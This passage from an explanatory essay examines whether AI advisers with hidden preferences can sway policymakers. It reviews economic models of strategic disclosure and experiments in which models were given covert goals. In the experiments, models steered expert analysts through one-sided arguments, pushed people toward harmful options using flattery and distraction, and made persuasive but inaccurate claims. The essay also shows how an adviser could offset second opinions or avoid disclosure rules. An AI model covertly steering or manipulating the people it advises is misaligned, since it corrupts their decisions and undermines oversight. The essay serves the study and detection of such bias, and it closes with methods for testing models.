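Cheap talk fails completely if the choice is yes or no and the adviser wants a yes whatever the evidence shows. The adviser will always say whatever produces a yes, so its advice carries no information. Even this adviser can be useful on a different question. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and hearing the answer raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an adviser that wants the retraining programme extended might be reliable on which version of the course works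 better, provided it has no favourite.

### Facts the adviser can hide but not falsify

The minister's office can check more than cheap talk models assume, because the evaluations exist on paper. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied advisers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Milgrom's *Good news and bad news* applied the idea to a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds about the product is unfavourable.

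Suppose a programme has between 0 and 10 favourable evaluations, with each number equally likely. The adviser wants as much funding as possible and can either prove the number or stay silent. The minister funds the programme in proportion to the expected number. If every adviser stayed silent, the minister would expect five, so an adviser with six or more would gain by speaking up. Once those advisers speak up, the minister expects fewer than five from any adviser who stays silent.

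| Successes an adviser might have if it is silent | Average | Advisers who now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5 | those with 6 to 10 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | those with 3 to 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | those with 2 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | those with 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

In the end, only an adviser with no successes gains nothing by speaking, and the minister correctly infers this from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. The same reasoning lets the minister correct the six-pilot brief, and the only extra fact needed is that ten pilots were evaluated. The minister counts the four missing pilots as failures and arrives at 80%, the same figure as after reading everything, instead of 98%.

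Unravelling depends on conditions that policy advice often fails to meet. One is that the minister knows what evidence the adviser holds. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) credits a 1994 paper by Shin with showing that a leader cannot draw a firm conclusion from silence if the adviser may simply not know. Suppose a programme is equally likely to work or fail, and there is a 50% chance that the adviser has found a decisive study. The adviser reports a good result and hides a bad one. If the adviser is silent, there is a one-third chance that it is hiding a bad result and a two-thirds chance that it found no study, so the minister's estimate that the programme works falls to 33% rather than zero. The estimate falls just as far when the adviser is honest and found nothing. An office that gave an AI model all the evidence knows what the model has seen, but if the model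 searched for evidence itself, the office needs a record of what it found.

Another condition is that the minister can respond by degrees. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can stop early when there are only a few possible actions. Suppose the minister will extend the programme nationwide only if the expected number of successes in ten evaluations is at least six. The adviser writes that "at least two" of the evaluations found gains, and attaches two. If every adviser with between two and ten successes writes this, their average number of successes is exactly six, so the minister extends the programme. An adviser with nine successes could say more, but has no reason to. The programme goes ahead in nine of the eleven possible cases, compared with five under full information, even though nobody has lied and the minister has reasoned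 correctly.

Another stable outcome is possible. If the minister reads every vague total as the lowest number consistent with it, advisers with six or more successes will report enough of them to prove it.

Finally, readers have to draw the inference, and many don't. Few of the sellers in the land negotiation described earlier saw through the buyer's evasive answer.

### When the adviser chooses the test

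An adviser who must report every result in full can still influence a decision by choosing which study to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a suspect and must by law report the outcome to a judge. With the paper's numbers, the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the programme works and will adopt it if that chance rises to 50%. The adviser wants the programme adopted whether or not it works.

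With no study, the minister never adopts. With a perfect study, the minister adopts 30% of the time. The adviser's best choice is a study that a working programme always passes and that a failing one passes three times in seven. For 100 programmes like this one, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme works | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Programme does not work | 30 | 40 | 70 |
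| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the programmes that pass do work, which just meets the minister's threshold, so the minister adopts 60% of the time. The minister knows how the study works and why the adviser chose it, and adopting after a pass is still reasonable. But the study doesn't help the minister make more correct decisions. Rejecting all 100 programmes would have been right 70 times. Following the study is also right 70 times, 30 among the passes and 40 among the fails.

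Probability theory requires the minister's beliefs after the study, averaged over its possible results, to equal the belief beforehand, which here is 30% (60% × 50% + 40% × 0%). The adviser cannot raise this average, so it designs the study to leave as many cases as possible exactly at the threshold and the rest at 0%. The highest chance of adoption it can achieve is therefore the starting probability divided by the threshold. A minister who could credibly insist on 75% certainty would cut adoption to 40% and be right 90 times in 100, because the adviser would have to offer a better study. But that rule is hard to stick to when a study puts the probability at 60% and adopting looks sensible.

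Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that an adviser whose aims are closer to the decision-maker's may communicate less, whereas in cheap talk closer aims usually lead to more communication.

An AI model that designs a pilot, or chooses how to analyse the data before they arrive, is roughly in the prosecutor's position. A model that has already read the ten evaluations is not, because it has the results when it chooses what to report. Wolitzky warns that it is often inappropriate to assume that an adviser commits in advance, but Titova and Zhang show that the assumption may not matter much. With two possible actions and evidence that comes in fine enough gradations, an adviser who knows the facts can do as well by choosing which true statement to make as by committing in advance. In the "at least two" example, no study designed in advance could have won the adviser more than nine cases in eleven.

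### Advice that leans toward the reader

In these models the adviser has the same bias toward every reader, but a sycophantic AI's bias varies with the reader. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that AI models affirm the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than humans do.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than the person it advises and cares about accuracy and about how well off that person feels. This gives it a reason to tilt its advice toward what the person would like to believe. A sophisticated reader expects the tilt and corrects for it, but still learns less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. A reader who underestimates the tilt mistakes it for information, and the factual beliefs of people with different politics diverge.

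Egorov and Sonin find that the tilt matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs differ. A minister who campaigned on retraining but privately doubts that it works is at greater risk from tilted advice than one who never had doubts. Better-informed people also get less tilted and more informative advice, so a minister who hasn't read the evaluations of retraining will get a less reliable summary of them.

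Careful reasoning may not protect a reader from a biased adviser in a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to validate what the user says. The user can become dangerously confident in a false belief, even when the chatbot never invents a fact and the user knows it may be sycophantic.

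An experiment on real choices had more reassuring results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some of them discussed the decision with an AI model. The model gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite. Prompting the model to be more sycophantic reduced this effect, but still didn't push people further apart than having no conversation.

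Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to even slanted answers containing considerations people had missed, and accuracy did improve on tasks with a correct answer. These findings count against the more alarming prediction for naive readers, at least in short conversations with a typical amount of sycophancy. They don't show what would happen if an adviser chose its information to serve its own aim.

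### When a better-informed adviser reveals less

Denisenko and colleagues show when choosing the most capable adviser available can backfire. In their model, an official advising a leader sees evidence about how far policy should move from the status quo. The official can disclose or withhold this evidence but can't falsify it. The leader wants policy to follow the evidence. The official wants a smaller change, but receives a reward for reporting something.

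A leader will change policy more on the word of a well-informed official, so a well-informed official who dislikes change has more to lose by reporting. An official who wants no change at all withholds only the evidence that calls for the largest changes. With the reward and the variance of the best policy both set at 1, this official reports the evidence 84% of the time when its noise also has a variance of 1, and 74% of the time when the evidence is four times as precise.

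When the reward is small enough, the leader does best with an official of limited competence. But with a reward of 0.1 and the same official, even the ideal level of competence removes only about 2% of the leader's expected squared error, so the leader's main problem is the official's aims. If the official wants policy to move at least half as far as the leader does, they report everything and more competence is always better.

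A rule requiring officials to disclose what they know helps if they already have the information. If they can choose whether to look for it, the rule gives the most competent officials a reason not to look. An AI model can avoid the rule in the same way if it chooses its own searches, but not if it has only a fixed set of documents.

The conclusion also depends on the kind of bias. Denisenko and colleagues note that if the bias is a constant push in one direction, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, a more competent adviser would reveal more. So a minister who doesn't know what kind of bias an AI model has can't tell whether a more capable version would reveal more.

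### A second opinion the adviser can predict

The minister might check the brief against a personal AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) considers what happens if the adviser expects this. Anyone can put the same question to a popular assistant, so the adviser can predict its answer, but may not know whether the minister will consult it.

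In the model, the decision-maker takes a weighted average of a starting guess and whatever recommendations arrive. Suppose the minister's starting guess is that the programme raises employment by 4 percentage points, and the assistant would also recommend 4. The adviser wants the minister's final estimate to be 6. The minister gives the adviser the same weight as the starting guess, and the assistant twice as much.

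| How often the minister consults the assistant | Adviser's best recommendation | Minister's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 6 |
| Half the time | 8.8 | 6.4 without the assistant, 5.2 with it |
| Always | 12 | 6 |

A minister who always seeks a second opinion makes exactly the decision the adviser wants, because the adviser exaggerates enough to offset that opinion. The adviser misses its target only when it is unsure whether the minister will ask. By this logic, the minister should consult other sources unpredictably, or use one whose answer the adviser cannot reproduce. A later section covers consulting several advisers who respond to one another.

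A careful reader in the earlier sense would be suspicious of a recommendation of 12, but Liu and Sinchaisri's decision-maker is not. If the true figure is 6, their adviser is correcting the assistant's mistake rather than manipulating the decision-maker. They also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people, who did combine all the sources and gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first guess. The final forecasts were more accurate on average when a simple rule adjusted the advice to offset the assistant's error, though errors remained.

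### Not knowing which way the adviser leans

Most of these results assume that the reader knows what the adviser wants. A prosecutor wants convictions and a salesman wants sales, but the minister may not know whether an AI model favours the programme, opposes it or has no bias.

In the cheap-talk model, the minister can learn more from the adviser without knowing the direction of its bias. Suppose the bias is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and the adviser again says "low" or "high". The minister now responds to "low" with 0.26 and to "high" with 0.74. An adviser biased upward says "high" whenever the best share is above 0.4, and one biased downward says it whenever the best share is above 0.6. The advice removes 69% of the minister's expected squared error, compared with 63% when the minister knew the bias was +0.1, because an adviser that expects no correction in a particular direction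 has less reason to exaggerate.

But the remaining errors now tend in the direction of the adviser's bias. The average decision is correct, at 0.5, when the minister knows the bias, but rises to 0.548 when the minister doesn't know it and the adviser leans upward. The minister would hardly notice this difference, and careful reading doesn't remove it.

The candour that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found is also less useful when the reader doesn't know the direction of the model's bias. If a model reports 0.6 and its bias is 0.1 in an unknown direction, the reader can't tell whether the true value is 0.5 or 0.7.

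Unravelling is weakened more, because it relies on knowing which news the adviser would want to hide. Suppose the adviser certainly has a decisive study and is equally likely to favour or oppose the programme. A supporter reports success and hides failure, while an opponent does the reverse. Silence is then as likely to hide a success as a failure, so half the time the minister learns nothing from the study and stays at 50%.

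A biased adviser in this position also has a reason to look balanced. Denisenko and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Dziuda, in which the decision-maker doesn't know the expert's preferences. The expert never discloses everything, but gives arguments both for and against its favoured option to pass for an honest adviser. Including some of the option's weaknesses in a brief is therefore poor evidence of the adviser's good faith.

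People who watch an adviser over time may still misread the pattern of its advice. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, studied repeated advice from experts whose bias is uncertain. Participants distrusted experts who stuck to their advice because they seemed biased, and those who revised it because they seemed ignorant. They were much more willing to follow an algorithm. That may be sensible if the algorithm has no stake in the outcome, but the minister doesn't know whether this is true of an untrusted model.

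Suspicion also does harm when the adviser is honest. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) tested people whose interests matched those of a decision-maker who was wary of them. Most communicated poorly, and many communicated as if the decision-maker trusted them. Prompting them to think about how the decision-maker would respond reduced this mistake.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model depends least on knowing the adviser's motives. A minister who knows that ineffective programmes pass a study three times in seven can work out how strongly a pass supports a programme, without knowing who designed the study or why. But the minister does need to know the study's error rate, which is hard for a non-specialist to judge, and perhaps only the adviser has estimated it.

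All these calculations also require the reader to know the possibilities. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post by an economist, applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI. One commenter on the post expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. If the adviser leaves out an option, the minister can't infer anything from the omission without having already thought of that option.

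## Do people follow AI advisers that have hidden preferences?

In economic theory, careful readers know that their adviser is biased and correct for it. Several research groups have tested what happens when people don't know. They gave AI models a hidden preference and measured how far it moved the choices of the people the models advised. On technical questions, people followed the hidden preference most of the time. Related studies of political persuasion found smaller shifts, but these were still larger than campaign advertising usually produces.

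### An analysis settled by coin flips

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The experiment behind it tested whether experts really make those decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the experiment in full.

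The researchers recruited analysts experienced in causal inference (working out cause and effect from data). The analysts were asked to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional cooperative's farms and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. Fifty of the analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour.

Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to settle four questions of method, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip for each question decided which answer the analyst's agent would favour, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its side, not to misrepresent the data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted that side. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

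*AI advice and expert judgment*, by the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), reproduces the options. Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the results for each question.

| Question of method | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
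| How to weight the farms | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

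The minister's adviser makes the same kinds of choice when it combines ten pilot evaluations. For instance, choosing whether to weight farms by production or equally is much like choosing whether to count every participant equally or every pilot equally, which in the earlier example changed the programme's apparent effect from 1.8 percentage points to 4.8. If the analysts' four choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all of them, compared with 6% by chance.

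### Did the agent change anyone's mind?

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a meeting pulls the rest of the discussion toward it.

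The agent swayed analysts even when they had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% gives a rough idea of how often they would have changed their minds anyway. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is based on few cases. The 50 analysts made about 200 decisions about methods, and they can have taken a side before the agent did in at most about 46 of those.

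The agent influenced the analysts by disclosing arguments selectively, and did not need tricks. KIberblick quotes the researchers' explanation that its influence lay in "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

The analysts' accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (This figure is unrelated to the 77% of decisions in which the agent went first.) Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the analysts still recalled most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had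 influenced those who gave it more of the credit. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

Even before AI, professionals could be swayed by misleading information without acknowledging it. The Transmitter describes a study in which estate agents and undergraduates valued properties using listings with altered prices. The altered prices shifted the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

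A minister can't find out how much an AI model shaped a brief by asking the official who signed it, because the official may answer honestly and still be wrong. Turner makes a similar point about disclosure, and adds that an analysis can have correct code and calculations while depending on choices its author barely considered.

### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence over whether analysts recommended extending the programme. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no influence, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

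TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the unadjusted p-value was 0.037, which would pass, and that both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only effects in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them. The agent may also have made analysts 23 points more willing to recommend something their own estimate did not support, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110). With 50 participants, the experiment could not reliably detect effects of this size.

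By this stage the analysts had an estimate of the productivity gain, and they mostly recommended whatever it implied under the task's threshold of 3–4%. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In a further analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's assigned preferences on those four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is less secure than the 86% because they had not planned this analysis in advance, and a rule fitted to so few cases can look more accurate than it would on new ones.

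If this holds up, it matters a lot for policy advice. An adviser that wanted the retraining programme extended might gain little by urging the minister to extend it, because the minister already has views on that and will be on guard. It could gain more by helping an official decide, weeks earlier, whether to count people in work or hours worked, and whether to include people who dropped out of the course. Nobody would think of these choices as the policy decision, and the official would defend them as their own.

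### Were the analysts wrong to follow?

TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a sensible argument for a sensible method doesn't mean giving up your independence. Both options were defensible, so following the agent's advice wasn't a mistake. The agent may also have prevented mistakes. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that another 11 analysts chose to work without it. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. They had less experience on average, so the agent didn't necessarily cause these differences, but a minister's office on a short deadline would still find the figures attractive.

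The objection is fair for one analyst working on one analysis, but weaker when many people use the same model. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Human analysts would presumably have split more evenly on questions with two good answers. If three departments separately used this model to help evaluate the retraining programme, they could easily choose the same methods and reach the same conclusion, and the minister would take this as three independent confirmations.

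The experiment probably overstates how strongly an ordinary model pushes, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to make their effect measurable. It also covered only one task, with synthetic data, in a field that was new to the participants. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. Officials with a decade of experience in employment policy might have firmer views about how to measure it. The researchers also published their analysis plan later than they should have, after the first 17 participants had started, but flexible analysis is unlikely to have created an effect of 72 points.

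### Steering people to worse options

Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would follow a model toward an option that is bad for them, which the evidence above does not show. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (published in *PNAS* in September 2026), they gave 233 people either financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each person talked to one of three AI advisers. A neutral adviser tried to help. A second had the hidden goal of steering the person toward an option that was worse for them. A third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics for achieving it.

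The first version of the paper gave these figures for how often people's preferences shifted toward harmful options:

| Adviser | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 62% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 42% |

Over a third of people moved the wrong way on financial decisions even with the neutral adviser, so the hidden goal accounts for roughly 25 to 30 percentage points in each kind of decision. The list of tactics had no detectable additional effect, but with fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest one.

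Participants generally rated the manipulative advisers as helpful, and few noticed anything wrong. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those with the hidden-goal adviser reported signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose adviser also had the tactics. That difference could be due to chance. In the emotional scenarios, 8% reported such signs with the hidden-goal adviser and 3% with the neutral adviser, which had no hidden goal.

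Sabour and colleagues also classified the tactics in the conversations. Making the person feel good was the most common, at 30% of the tactics in financial conversations and 46% in emotional ones. Diverting attention came second in the financial conversations, at 23%. Fabricating information accounted for only 4% of the tactics in financial conversations and 2% in emotional ones, so an adviser checked for false statements could still have used nearly all of its methods.

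The participants were choosing for themselves in made-up scenarios, and few of them probably had expert knowledge. But expertise is not a dependable defence. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used it.

People also accept AI suggestions that are wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered hard questions with the help of deliberately false AI suggestions, and could always answer "I don't know". With the suggestions, they admitted ignorance far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect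 only slightly, which suggests that people may not check AI advice properly even when something depends on it.

### Ten thousand conversations with a model that takes sides

In the largest experiment on hidden goals, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues ran it as nine studies, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each country.

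In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. One of the Indian proposals, for example, would replace all farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment to each farming household. Participants then learned more about the proposal in one of three ways and rated it again:

- One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, either to build support for the proposal or to build opposition, and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt.
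- Another group talked to a model with the same sort of covert goal, but with instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- The remaining group turned over six cards with written arguments, all on one side.

The model told not to deceive is the closer match to an untrusted adviser with a hidden aim. The cards are an unusually demanding comparison because they also gave people only one side. Any advantage for the model is therefore in addition to the effect of reading one-sided material, and the study doesn't show how far the model or the cards moved people compared with a balanced account.

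On public policy, both models did better than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned the model's way, winning over opponents, and getting people to say they would sign a petition. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models on any of these measures, even though the model with explicit instructions used manipulative techniques in 30% of its replies and the other in 9%. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals when a conversation was already going badly.

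The lack of a difference fits with what Sabour and colleagues found. In both experiments, an adviser with a hidden goal influenced people about as much as one that also had manipulative techniques. The comparison isn't exact, since Sabour's hidden-goal adviser was free to invent facts, and the result did not hold everywhere in the DeepMind study. On finance, the model with explicit instructions strengthened people's existing leanings more than the model without them. On health, the model without them strengthened those leanings less than the cards did. Still, a minister has little reason to feel safer just because a policy brief contains no emotional pressure.

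The results varied widely by subject and country. The models had the most influence over investment choices and the least over health. This may be partly due to the cards, which were particularly persuasive in the health studies, where they took the form of reviews by other users. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison. On policy, for instance, they were more willing to sign petitions or give money, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country or subject doesn't predict the results in another. None of their participants was a policymaker, so by the same reasoning the results don't predict how a cabinet would respond.

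### Political persuasion

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how far AI models can shift political opinions. They tested persuasion in general rather than advisers with hidden preferences, but they show what makes a model persuasive much better than the other experiments do.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The strongest set-up, which combined every technique they had tested, moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. A conversation with a leading model was 40–50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

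They also found that tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little persuasive effect. Larger models were more persuasive, but the way developers trained and instructed a model mattered more. Training specifically for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the variation in persuasiveness between models.

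Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly a third of claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the false claims made the models more persuasive. It seems more likely that when a model produces as many factual claims as it can, it runs out of accurate ones.

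This suggests that fact-checking would remove some of the errors but not much of the influence. The models in the study are now old, and a newer model that knows more could supply plenty of true facts for one side. It might then lose less accuracy while remaining just as persuasive, so looking for mistakes is not a reliable way to detect a persuasive model.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports on conversations about real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. These models too persuaded mainly with facts and evidence. When the researchers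 stopped the model in the Polish experiment from using facts and evidence, most of the effect disappeared. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The size of the effect seems to depend on how firmly people already hold a view. Most Americans already had a view of Trump in 2024, and the models barely changed it. The models changed opinions on a less familiar policy more. Many of the analysts choosing how to weight the farms in a fictional cooperative probably had no opinion beforehand, and most of the group followed the agent's advice. The studies measured different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the order of the results fits this explanation.

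A minister is likely to be harder for an AI adviser to sway on some questions than on others. A minister who campaigned on retraining may be as hard to sway on the programme as a voter is on a candidate. When choosing between two ways of adjusting for dropouts, the same minister is probably easier to sway than the analysts were.

### Do laboratory effects carry over?

Sceptics argue that experiments like these exaggerate how well persuasion works in ordinary life. Researchers pay people to sit through a conversation that most would never have started. DeepMind's participants couldn't leave the browser window, which kept them from looking anything up. Outside a laboratory, voters can skip political advertisements and soon hear opposing arguments. Some participants may also guess what result the researchers want and respond accordingly.

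Research on election campaigns supports the sceptics. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mailings and similar methods. Its best estimate of their average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns changed some minds well before election day, but those effects had usually faded by the time people voted.

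Effects also shrink when acting on a new opinion costs money. Maier and colleagues reported in November 2026 that AI persuasion had no detectable effect on donations. In DeepMind's policy studies, participants could donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a group campaigning for their side, and the models did no better than the cards at getting them to donate. But in its finance studies, the models did get more people to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments. It may be harder to persuade people to give money away than to influence how they use it for themselves.

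It is unclear how much of this evidence from campaigns applies to advisers. Campaigns struggle to get attention, whereas a minister has asked for the brief and will read it. If the minister decides within a week, it matters less that the persuasive effect fades over a month. A minister, unlike a donor, isn't spending their own money, so a null result on donations is weak evidence about whether a brief can shift public money between programmes.

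Two of the sceptics' points apply better to a ministry. Some of a minister's colleagues will know the pilots, others will want the money for something else, and they will argue with the brief. None of the experiments included such colleagues. Ministers also have more reason to be careful than someone earning a few dollars in an online study. Payment had only a small effect in the experiments with false suggestions, which is a reason not to count on this too much, but small payments are a poor test of how people behave when their careers are at stake.

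The experiments could understate the danger. Nearly all of them measured a single conversation, whereas the German digital minister described returning to the model repeatedly. The researchers also mostly gave their models simple instructions to take a side. A model pursuing its own aim could try to sway users only on the questions that matter most to that aim, which would be hard to detect in an average effect.

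Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophancy experiment found that an ordinary model could improve people's decisions even while giving slanted answers, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic reading. The worrying results come from models that have a side to argue for, and users can't easily tell which kind they are using.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested senior officials making real decisions, which is the most important gap in the evidence. The closest participants were Anthropic's analysts, who do the kind of work that ministers read in summary but weren't accountable to anyone for the result. Testing officials directly would be hard, because no government should let researchers secretly bias the advice behind a real policy. Researchers could instead give former ministers and senior civil servants the papers from an old decision and a model whose preference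 had been set by coin flip, then let them question the model for a week with their usual staff.

The experiments also don't show whether people defer more to an AI model than they would to a human adviser. Anthropic's study had no comparison group with a human colleague arguing for one option just as confidently. Perhaps analysts would have followed a colleague 86% of the time too, in which case the main new risk would be the number of offices relying on the same model. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which AI models were more persuasive than people paid to persuade, including political consultants, but persuading a stranger online is different from advising a colleague.

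No one has measured how deference changes with experience. An official who catches a model slanting one brief might distrust the next ten, but after six months of reliable advice, the same official might stop reading the evaluations. That would be the best time for a model with a hidden aim to act on it. Researchers can't learn from an hour-long experiment which response is more common.

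## Can testing reveal an adviser's bias?

Few people in these experiments noticed that their adviser favored one side, and many rated it as helpful, so users' impressions are a poor guide to bias. Testing the model itself makes more sense. Unlike a civil servant, a model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the tester gives the model the same decision twice and changes one detail that should make no difference. Suppose two firms, Northgate and Calder, have bid to run the retraining courses. The minister's office asks the model which bid is better, then swaps the firms' names and asks again. A model that judges the bids on their merits will choose the same bid both times, while a model that favours Northgate will tend to choose whichever bid has Northgate's name on it. AlgorithmWatch's nuclear-power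 experiment worked this way, changing only the organisation credited with an argument.

The office can also vary the wording, for example by giving each bid's results as people placed in work or as people still unemployed. It should vary the order of the bids in every test, because some models favour whichever option comes first or last. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals and found that swapping the order could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. If the office always listed Northgate first, it could mistake a preference for the first option for loyalty to Northgate.

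*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave models 80 pairs of possible next steps for a research project, controlled for the order of the options, and separated stable disagreements with the human authors from unstable choices. Only a stable preference can be evidence of a bias toward something in the options themselves.

### How many trials it takes

A single swapped pair proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The office could instead take two equally good bids, assign the names at random in each trial, and count how often the model picks Northgate. An unbiased model would pick it about half the time.

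Say the model actually picks Northgate 60% of the time. The office will accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an unbiased model (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching this one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of trials is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The square roots measure how much a single trial varies for an unbiased model and for a biased one. 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The office would conclude that the model was biased if it picked Northgate at least 111 times or at most 83 times in the 194 trials.

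| How often the model picks Northgate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Even 4,900 trials would cost very little compared with a national retraining programme, so a government could afford to test for the two-point bias that changed twenty decisions across a thousand offices in an earlier example.

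The trials have to be independent, though, which is harder to arrange. Running one pair of bids 194 times shows what the model does with that pair but gives little evidence about others. The office might instead use 20 pairs and run each ten times. If half the variation in the answers comes from differences between the pairs, those 200 runs provide only as much information as about 36 independent trials.

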